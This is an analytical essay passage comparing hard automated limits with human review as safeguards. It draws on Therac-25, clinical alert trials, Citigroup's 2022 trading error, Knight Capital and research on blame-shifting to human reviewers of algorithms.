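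A limit gives this protection only if it is independent of the system it limits. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Nancy Leveson noted that where companies still use hardware backups, software often controls them. The same fault could then cause the danger and disable the protection. The case's evidence about AECL's motives is also incomplete. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so information about the company's management is partial.

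### How industries describe relying too much on people

Several industries have their own term for what went wrong at AECL or for something similar. The terms place the blame differently and so suggest different remedies.

| Term | Industry | What it blames | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker action | Hospitals | The measure that investigators chose after an accident | Choose a measure that depends less on memory and attention |
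| Use error | Medical devices | A design that makes a mistake likely | Redesign the device and test it with typical users |
| Reliance on procedural controls | Chemical and other process plants | A plant that is safe only if people follow instructions | Reduce the hazard, then add physical and automatic protection |
| Untested assumptions about pilot response | Aviation | A safety analysis that counts on a quick and correct reaction | Test the reaction realistically, or design the aircraft so that it does not depend on it |
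| Normalisation of deviance | Spaceflight | An organisation that has grown used to warning signs | Stop and investigate when something departs from the design |

"Weaker action" describes the response to an accident, not its cause. A panel may correctly conclude that a nurse forgot a step and still choose a weak action, such as reminding her.

Device makers now say "use error" instead of "user error", which moves attention from the person to the interface. If a Therac-25 operator resumed treatment after a cryptic message and we call that a use error, the natural remedy is a clearer message, or a machine that will not resume until someone has found the fault, rather than retraining the operator. The term still covers only mistakes in using a device, not a manufacturer's decision to remove an interlock.

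Process engineers divide safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural ones. Keeping a smaller stock of a toxic chemical is inherent, a wall around the tank is passive, an automatic shut-off valve is active, and an instruction to close the valve by hand is procedural. Relying on procedural controls is a fault in the plant's design, even if an operator did forget to close the valve. Kletz compared blaming an accident on human error to blaming a fall on gravity. The explanation is true but does not help prevent the next accident.

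Critics in aviation focus on an earlier stage, when a manufacturer decides how dangerous a fault would be. If the analysis assumes that pilots will recognise the fault and respond within seconds, the fault looks less serious and the manufacturer has less reason to limit the system. Boeing's assumptions about pilots of the 737 MAX are the best-known example. Unlike the other criticisms, this one is compatible with the view that relying on a person may be reasonable, provided that the manufacturer has tested whether ordinary pilots can do what the analysis expects.

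"Normalisation of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described how engineers and managers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the next decision easier, and the organisation's idea of what was normal changed. The engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, so disciplining rule-breakers would not have solved the problem.

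Vaughan was writing about people who review a design, but something similar can happen to people who supervise a machine. A Therac-25 operator who had resumed treatment after dozens of harmless pauses had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Nurses on the dalteparin ward had also grown used to doses outside the reference range. Normalisation of deviance overlaps with automation complacency, in which a person monitoring a system that usually works becomes less watchful, but it involves a whole group coming to accept the warning signs. Retraining one supervisor does little if everyone else on the ward still accepts them.

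None of these terms puts the main blame on the operator, although operators often take it, a pattern Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone. The terms also apply to safeguards other than supervision. Staff who override a warning every day without harm can come to see the override as part of the job, and the same can happen when they remove a guard to work faster. ISO 12100 cautions that if a protective measure is hard to keep in working order, people may bypass it to keep using the machine.

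## The case for human judgement, and what hard limits cost

The designers of a radiotherapy machine know that a beam above a certain intensity is dangerous for every patient. In hospitals and banks, however, an automated system's output can often be right for one person and dangerous for another, and the facts that distinguish the two cases may never reach the software. An organisation may therefore have good reasons besides cost to have a person check such outputs.

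### What a fixed limit misses and what it blocks

Whoever sets a limit must define the dangerous output beforehand. That is easy enough for a tenfold overdose, but much harder for a computer-written summary of a patient's notes that leaves out an allergy, because the summary looks like any other. People can also use clues that nobody planned for. The nurse who caught the dalteparin overdose noticed the colour of a band on a box, and it is hard to imagine a designer building a check for that into prescribing software.

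Limits also block correct outputs. In a hypothetical hospital, a limit blocks five prescriptions a month that would each have harmed a patient, along with 100 correct ones. If a pharmacist can release each correct prescription in two minutes, the releases take a little over three hours a month. If release takes a day and the delay harms one patient in 20, the limit harms as many patients as it protects. Dangerous outputs are usually rare, so a limit that blocks only 1% of correct prescriptions can still block far more correct prescriptions than dangerous ones.

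A designer can write exceptions into the limit, but each exception needs data that the software may not have, while a doctor can look at the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it more than half the time. They most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient, which suggests they had read the recommendation and had sound reasons to wait. A hard stop could have pushed them into prescribing before they were sure. However, they chose these reasons from a list, and a busy doctor can pick "will review chart" without meaning to do it.

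### Forty-two controls in four hospitals

Liberati and colleagues argue that the hierarchy of controls misjudges these human measures in healthcare. They studied teams in Safer Clinical Systems, a British programme that trained hospital staff to look for hazards before an accident happened. Six sites took part in this phase, between 2014 and 2016. Two never reached the stage of planning controls. The other four planned 42 in total, with one team working on sepsis, one on blood clots and two on medication errors.

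Two of the researchers independently sorted the controls into the hierarchy's five levels. They agreed on 86% and settled the rest with the third researcher. The only control that counted as substitution was a hospital's plan to use one standard pump in place of the three types of device for preventing blood clots in use on different wards. Six were engineering controls, mostly new technology such as an electronic system for checking patients' medicine lists.

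The remaining 35, or 83%, were administrative, which rank as weak in the hierarchy. The share of weak measures was almost the same in the Hong Kong investigations, although those panels were responding to accidents and the British teams were trying to prevent them. Looking for hazards early does not seem to have led the teams to stronger measures.

The 35 had little in common. Ten changed how a ward worked, for example by keeping sepsis equipment together on a trolley or reducing noise during important tasks. Ten more changed roles, skills or shifts, for example by bringing in senior nurses. The teams also planned standard procedures, structured handovers, training, patient surveys and a noticeboard for the month's best performers. Only two of the 35 were cross-checks or safety monitoring.

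Liberati and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the hierarchy can predict which of these would succeed. First, it sorts measures by their visible form and ignores their quality. A lecture and a realistic team simulation both count as training, but there is no reason to expect the same results from them. Second, a measure has to fit the hazard. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more good than new equipment. Third, the hierarchy leaves out the conditions a measure needs, such as support from managers and from clinicians whom colleagues respect, and it can miss slow effects such as a change in a ward's culture.

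They prefer a scheme without ranks, such as the one by the safety researchers Charles Vincent and René Amalberti. Under that scheme, strict limits on exposure to risk suit care that staff can define precisely. Where conditions change quickly, improving monitoring and helping staff adapt may be better.

Liberati and colleagues classified what the teams planned but did not measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm, so the study does not test any of this. The idea of fit is also easy to abuse, because a hospital that wants the cheaper option can nearly always describe training as a good fit for its problem. With a ranking, the hospital at least has to explain why it passed over the higher options. Since so few of the 35 involved one person checking another, the study supports supervision less than it supports measures that rely on people in general.

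### A trial of a near-hard stop

In a Philadelphia trial, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared a limit directly with a human check. They tested both on prescriptions that combined warfarin, which thins the blood, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Strom described this interaction as one of the very few that research had shown to be important; most of those that software warns about matter far less. The university's hospital already had pharmacists phone any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them.

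In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals either to the existing phone calls or to a near-hard stop, in which the prescribing software blocked the second drug and displayed a notice prohibiting the combination except in urgent cases. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* that clinicians could get round the block by phoning the pharmacy or by typing in that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians used the typed exception for only seven alerts.

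The university's ethics board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it worried about the patients whose doctors would get only a phone call, even though this was the hospital's normal practice. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for problems every month.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not re-order the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians shown the near-hard stop gave a desirable response to 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the other group, 148 orders would have set off the alert, and 20 of them (13.5%) had a desirable response. The near-hard stop worked best in its first three months and then lost some of its effect, but the two groups still differed at the end.

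The ten-minute window may have favoured the software, because an alert appears at once and a pharmacist may take more than ten minutes to phone. More seriously, the measure counted it as a success when a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

The block delayed or prevented treatment for four of the 52 patients involved in this group's alerts, or about one in 13. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The ethics board had initially worried about patients who would not get the block, but it ended the trial early because of these four cases, in February 2007, after about six months.

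The researchers found no infection or blood clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. They also did not know how many bleeds the near-hard stop had prevented, because finding out would have meant reviewing the records of the patients who went on to receive both drugs. Strom and Schinnar therefore say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The board may have been right to stop, but it knew about the four delays and not how many bleeds had been prevented, so its decision does not show that the phone calls were safer.

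By 2010 the hospitals were relying on a pharmacist's call again. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs. This was the right treatment for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, so a complete ban would have been wrong for them however well the software enforced it.

### Warnings that people can override

A soft stop avoids these delays because the user can continue, but for the same reason it often changes nothing. *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* covers 555,626 alerts about opioids and benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. The alerts influenced the prescriber's decision 18.1% of the time. They had more effect when the patient had more risk factors, and more in long-term care (35.1%) than in emergency medicine (11.1%), where prescribers have less time to reconsider.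 Whether 18.1% is a good result depends on how many of the other decisions were right.

Research on prescribing alerts is mostly favourable but weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Alerts that check whether a dose is within the normal range helped in six of the seven studies that measured their effect separately. But only eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 less rigorous studies. Most of those 56 did not account for seasonal changes, so some of the improvement they reported may have had other causes.

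Better prescribing also does not guarantee healthier patients. Seven of the studies found that patients did better, such as by having fewer falls or shorter hospital stays, but most of the studies did not look at patients' health. One recorded more infections after surgery, which its authors considered within acceptable limits.

Emily Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of hard stops. According to TechTarget, a technology news publisher, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but warned hospitals to look for possible harms and to involve users throughout the design. In one of the studies, clinicians accepted the hard stops, probably because they rarely encountered one.

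Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, can have both soft and hard limits. A hospital loads the pump with a list of drugs and a normal range for each. If a nurse enters a rate outside the soft limit, the pump sounds a warning, and the nurse can confirm the rate or change it. If the rate is beyond the hard limit, the nurse has to change it. Suppose a sedative has a soft limit of 5 mg an hour and a hard limit of 15 mg an hour. A patient who has built up tolerance may need 7 mg an hour, and the nurse can confirm that rate after a moment's thought. The pump will not start if the nurse types 30 instead of 3.

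This arrangement can still fail. A nurse who confirms many justified rates in a shift may confirm a wrong one out of habit, and typing 13 instead of 3 would trigger only the soft warning. The limits also don't protect the patient if the nurse picks the wrong drug from the library or runs the pump without the library.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

In May 2022 a London trader at Citigroup, an American bank, overrode hundreds of warnings at once. The bank's order system had both kinds of stop, which its regulators call hard and soft blocks. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks are run safely.

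According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the size before going on. But a data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the price. The field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

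A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which stopped any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The basket as a whole had only a soft block, set at $100 million, and its warning did not include the total because of the failed data feed. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

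| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stop the largest orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trader overrides the warnings and sends the rest | 291 | $196bn |
| The trading system rejects orders with missing data or for closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspends orders after selling begins | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders still open to sale when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |

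Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after sending it. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within the first five minutes. The bank lost $48 million.

The staff who monitored for such errors did little to help. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to a team that normally watched clients' orders. That team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. As the market fell, its members phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why. Another monitoring team's software had filtered out nearly all the alerts. This team emailed its colleagues 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

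The trader noticed the mistake through a separate system that measured the desk's risk. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain if they fell. The trader knew roughly what the figure should be, but the monitoring teams did not. Human judgement eventually stopped the sale, although automatic controls had already held back most of the $444 billion.

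Citigroup already had a better limit in New York, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The desk there had introduced it in 2013 and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket, which was more than 100 times the limit. It would not have affected the sale the trader intended, which was about one-seventieth of the limit.

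Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the error. It had already cut the maximum for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Both changes were quick compared with the months or years that a software fix can take in Hong Kong's hospitals. Their speed suggests that cost was not the main reason London had gone without the block for nine years.

The PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. In June of that year the bank's own auditors tested 19 controls on the business that included this desk, and found that 16 were manual. They judged all 19 to be operating effectively, although they thought four were poorly designed. The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

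### Automatic limits for American brokers

American regulators already required automatic limits. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue. The rule requires a broker to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, falls outside suitable limits on price or size, or appears to be a duplicate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

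The rule covers orders that people type in as well as those that computers generate. A broker can rely on human checks only if no electronic system is involved before the trade. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) give the example of a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. Once anyone enters the order into a trading system, the limits have to be automatic. The SEC's staff were concerned that errors in automated trading can multiply before anyone has time to react.

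Knight Capital, a trading firm, had shown how fast this can happen. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly in its order-routing software, and on 1 August some orders triggered a defective old function still in the software. The software then could not detect when it had filled an order. The SEC (2013) found that the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff had less reason to treat them as urgent.

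The trades exceeded the position limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but Knight had not connected this limit to an automatic control that could stop new orders. According to the law firm WilmerHale, Knight relied on people to monitor its financial exposure. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

Knight's failure weakens the argument that organisations cannot limit dangers they have not foreseen. Few people would have predicted that old code would start running again in this way. Setting a limit on the firm's total exposure did not require predicting it, just as the Therac-25's shut-off circuit worked whatever had caused the excess radiation. A single numerical limit can cover many unforeseen causes if they all produce the same kind of harm. It is much less useful when harms differ in kind, as with the summary that leaves out an allergy.

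The rule has a gap because each broker chooses its own thresholds. The SEC's staff call the choice a matter of reasonable business judgement and expect brokers to be able to justify it. But a firm can set a limit so high that it rarely blocks anything, as Citigroup did in London with its $2 billion maximum for a single stock. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the failings it has found. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* adds that some firms trading bonds and similar products had not installed the hard blocks that the rule requires.

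### When a limit works

Limits work best when normal and dangerous outputs are far apart. A $4 billion ceiling is far above $58 million and far below $444 billion. Strom told HCPLive, a medical news site, that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable case was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic is different because some patients need both. If safe and dangerous outputs overlap, an organisation can still set a hard limit beyond the overlap and leave the rest to human judgement, as hospitals do with infusion pumps.

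The limit also needs to do little harm when it is wrong. A trader whose order is blocked by mistake can often enter it again within minutes, while two of the patients in Philadelphia waited three days for treatment. But a mistaken block can also lose a trading firm money. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup's London business to move 3.5 million shares from another bank by both buying and selling them at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders and resubmitted the first. They did not see the rejected sale until the market had closed. The purchase on its own pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

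The exchange's limit worked as intended, but it blocked a legitimate trade and left staff a few minutes to find a way round it. Citigroup later changed its software to check each exchange's limits before sending an order. Limits cause less trouble when people know about them before they need an exception.

Organisations also need a quick way to approve exceptions. In the good practice FINRA describes, a trader who needs more credit than the limit allows requests an increase, someone approves and records it, and the limit then returns to its original level. When staff release an order stopped by a soft block, they write down why, and a supervisor separately reviews their reasons. These steps require much more of people than a button that overrides several hundred warnings at once.

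Restoring a relaxed limit matters because temporary exceptions tend to last. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error in May 2022. At 5%, the system would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

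The researchers in Philadelphia had deliberately made the exception inconvenient so that clinicians would not use it by reflex. This probably made the near-hard stop more effective, but it also meant that a doctor with an urgent case had to make the phone call. A hospital could keep the block and have the software contact the pharmacist automatically, with a deadline for a decision. The workload would be small. Across both groups and both hospitals, clinicians placed 342 orders in about six months that triggered the alert or would have done so, fewer than two a day. At that rate, a pharmacist can look up each patient and speak to the doctor.

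## The case that supervision protects the organisation

An organisation may add human supervision because it wants to keep a useful system running and have someone else answer for the errors. This explanation is more suspicious than those of the engineers who put limits first and the clinicians who defend human judgement, who both assume that the organisation is trying to prevent harm. A limit serves these aims badly because it blocks some outputs that the organisation wants, and if it fails, suspicion falls on whoever set it. A reviewer can let nearly everything through, and if a dangerous output gets past, the organisation can blame the reviewer who approved it.

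### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's accident that they had little power to prevent, protecting the technology's reputation. She allows that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally". The paper's title, *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the people inside take less of the force.

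One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed. Without a reliable speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight software dropped the limit that normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft, just as the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up and kept pulling after a stall warning sounded, although recovering from a stall requires pointing the nose down.

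The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

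French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. In the second half of its story, CNN mentioned that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this reading. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that test, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so only the crew could be said to have failed.

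However, the case does not show that Airbus or Air France kept pilots in the cockpit to have someone to blame. Airliners had pilots long before they had this software, and Elish mainly explains how the press and the public assign blame, not why companies design systems as they do.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved something closer to a choice between a supervisor and a limit. Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo with a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but this did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a report that the braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. There were questions about whether she had been looking at her phone,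 but Uber had relied on her attention instead of using a limit the car already had.

Operators do not always take the blame. The press attributed the Therac-25 radiation overdoses to a computer malfunction. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after long inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and that the operators could hardly have known about the overdoses. A supervisor may be easiest to blame when they had some chance to intervene, even a poor one.

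Experiments suggest that people assign blame in this way without prompting from the press. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) argue that people hold drivers responsible for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compares a team of two people with a team of one person and an AI doing identical work. Participants shifted responsibility onto the person in the mixed team, although nothing in the scenario gave them a reason to. An organisation that adds a reviewer may therefore shift some of the blame onto that person without having to argue for it.

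### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a related case against governments. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and collected manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of American software: risk scores for criminal defendants, and a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. He kept 41 documents that require human oversight of government algorithms or give official guidance on it. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about the software.

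Green's survey shows what governments ask of the people they assign to oversee algorithms. Because he selected documents that prescribe oversight, the survey cannot show how common oversight is or how often governments restrict an algorithm instead.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions "solely" by machine, or extra protections for them | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A token reviewer may be enough to avoid the rule |
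| Human discretion | 14 | Guidance that judges need not follow a risk score | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and the suggested ingredients rarely help |

Green argues, as a general objection, that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. This claim depends on evidence about how many errors reviewers catch. Green also objects more generally that the policies make doubtful algorithms look acceptable and move responsibility from the leaders who bought them to the staff who use them.

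Green's example of false reassurance is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. There is no reason to use the score if it cannot change any sentence, and if it can, the court should have settled its doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness before letting judges see it.

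Green illustrates the shift in responsibility with a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet by the chief's account, the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the officers because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

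Agencies can also praise an algorithm while distancing themselves from it. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Green would replace human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how far the decision depends on individual judgement and show that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If it planned to have staff review the outputs, it would have to show by experiment that people can do this, preferably testing lay people first and then the staff themselves.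 It would also have to keep monitoring the staff once the algorithm was in use.

In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to go through a similar process and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Under this scheme, an agency could no longer answer doubts about an algorithm simply by adding a reviewer, because it would have to prove that the reviewer helps. The drawback is delay, even for algorithms that do better than the officials they assist. Green thinks some review could be improved, for example by having staff reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he would object to some uses of even perfect reviewers, because they would make it harder to challenge a system that is unjust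 when it works as intended.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

In medicine, a human reviewer may benefit the software company more than the hospital. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Their example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or reject it, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the patient is harmed, the doctor may still be legally accountable.

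Companies have a commercial reason to leave decisions to clinicians. Lawton and colleagues say that a system sold as support for clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one sold as a diagnostic tool, because the approval processes differ. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, quote an IBM consultant on Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments: "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do." A doctor who makes the decision is also responsible for the result. English hospitals have less choice, because NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision.

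In England and Wales, the law makes it easier for a patient to sue the clinician than the software company. To win a product liability claim, the patient must identify and prove a defect in the software, which can require expensive experts. Software supplied without hardware also appears not to count as a product under the relevant statute, which dates from 1987. A negligence claim against the clinician is simpler. The hospital normally pays, because an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongdoing, but the patient must first establish that the clinician was at fault. The clinician could try to recover some of the money from the software company, unless the company's contract rules this out.

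So the clinician takes the blame and the hospital pays, while the company may avoid both. A hospital that wanted only to save money on claims would have reason to object, and might prefer a limit that the supplier built and guaranteed, if it had the bargaining power to get one.

Smith and colleagues disagree with those who see no problem as long as the patient receives compensation and the doctor does not pay it personally. They argue that a lawsuit harms a doctor in other ways, and that a company that never pays for errors has little incentive to make its system safer than it needs to be to sell. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in accidents can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

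Another defence is that the clinician is in charge and should notice bad advice. Smith and colleagues answer that hospitals buy these systems to process information that a doctor cannot. A doctor who disagrees with the system therefore cannot easily tell whether it has made a mistake or found something the doctor missed. This reply is weaker for obvious errors, such as a tenfold overdose, and for systems that can explain their recommendations clearly.

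Some clinicians seem to expect blame for a machine's mistakes. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusts a machine's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide. The colleague would be at fault, the psychiatrist thought, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it". Other doctors in the study were unsure whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable.

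Lawton and colleagues would change what the software produces. It could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could discuss the predictions. The doctor would still be responsible for the decision, but would understand it better than someone who could only accept or reject a recommendation. The company could then be liable for wrong predictions, if the law on defective products covered software properly.

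### Oversight that exists on paper

A reviewer can take the blame without being able to prevent much harm. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to have human supervision but in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. This is also called nominal review. The reviewer may lack time, evidence, expertise or authority. For instance, an official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks.

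Such a review still produces a record that a person approved the decision. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that this record may be weak evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped an error. They want organisations to measure how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override or escalate a recommendation, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. Approval rates alone are ambiguous, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be careless or supervising a very good system. Their perspective article does not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

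The reviewer's options also matter. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a route planner that could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver step by step. They argue that closer involvement makes the system's reasoning easier to follow but responsibility harder to assign. If so, an organisation that wants one identifiable person to blame has a reason to let that person do little more than accept or reject what the system proposes.

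An organisation can also end up with nominal review without planning to. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that American policymakers increasingly treat human review as the default safeguard when governments use AI. But agencies often introduce AI to save time, and if managers then set targets that assume the time saved, officials who stop to question an output fall behind. Spatola warns that review can become "procedural theater".

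### What an organisation gains from a reviewer

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how review can benefit an organisation while leaving people as a whole worse off. Suppose each output is worth *b* to the organisation and has probability *p* of being wrong. Review costs *r* per output and catches a share *c* of the errors. Each error that gets through causes a loss of *L*. The organisation bears a share *s* of that loss, through compensation, fines or lost business, and patients or other people bear the rest.

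The expected loss from errors that the reviewer misses is *p*·(1−*c*)·*L* per output. The organisation gains by keeping the output under review when

*b* > *r* + *s*·*p*·(1−*c*)·*L*

but everyone together gains only when

*b* > *r* + *p*·(1−*c*)·*L*.

Suppose an output is worth 10 (*b*) and costs 1 to review (*r*). One output in a hundred contains an error (*p* = 0.01), and the reviewer catches half of these errors (*c* = 0.5). Each missed error causes a loss of 5,000 (*L*), of which the organisation bears 20% (*s* = 0.2). The expected loss per output is then 25, of which the organisation bears 5. Including review, each output costs the organisation 6 and everyone together 26, so the organisation gains 4 while everyone together loses 16. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, these costs fall to 2 and 6. Both are below 10, so the organisation's interest no longer conflicts with the collective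 interest.

The same figures can be used to compare other responses:

| Response | Organisation's gain per output | Everyone's gain per output |
|---|---|---|
| Use the output without review | 0 | −40 |
| Review that catches half the errors | 4 | −16 |
| Review that catches 90% of the errors | 8 | 4 |
| Review that catches nothing but halves the organisation's share of the loss | 4 | −41 |
| A free limit that stops every error but also blocks 70% of correct outputs | about 3 | about 3 |
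| Withdraw the output | 0 | 0 |

Review that catches half the errors is much better than no review, so the organisation can honestly call it a safety measure. But it is worse overall, counting everyone affected, than withdrawing the output or accepting the crude limit. The organisation still prefers review because review preserves the value of the outputs that the limit would block, and other people bear most of the harm from the errors that get through.

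A reviewer can also help the organisation by lowering *s*, its share of the loss. Suppose a reviewer misses every error, but courts and customers blame the reviewer, so the organisation's share falls from 20% to 10%. The organisation then gains 4 per output, the same as it would from a reviewer who caught half the errors and took none of the blame. This is the worst response in the table for everyone together, because they pay for the review and still suffer all the errors.

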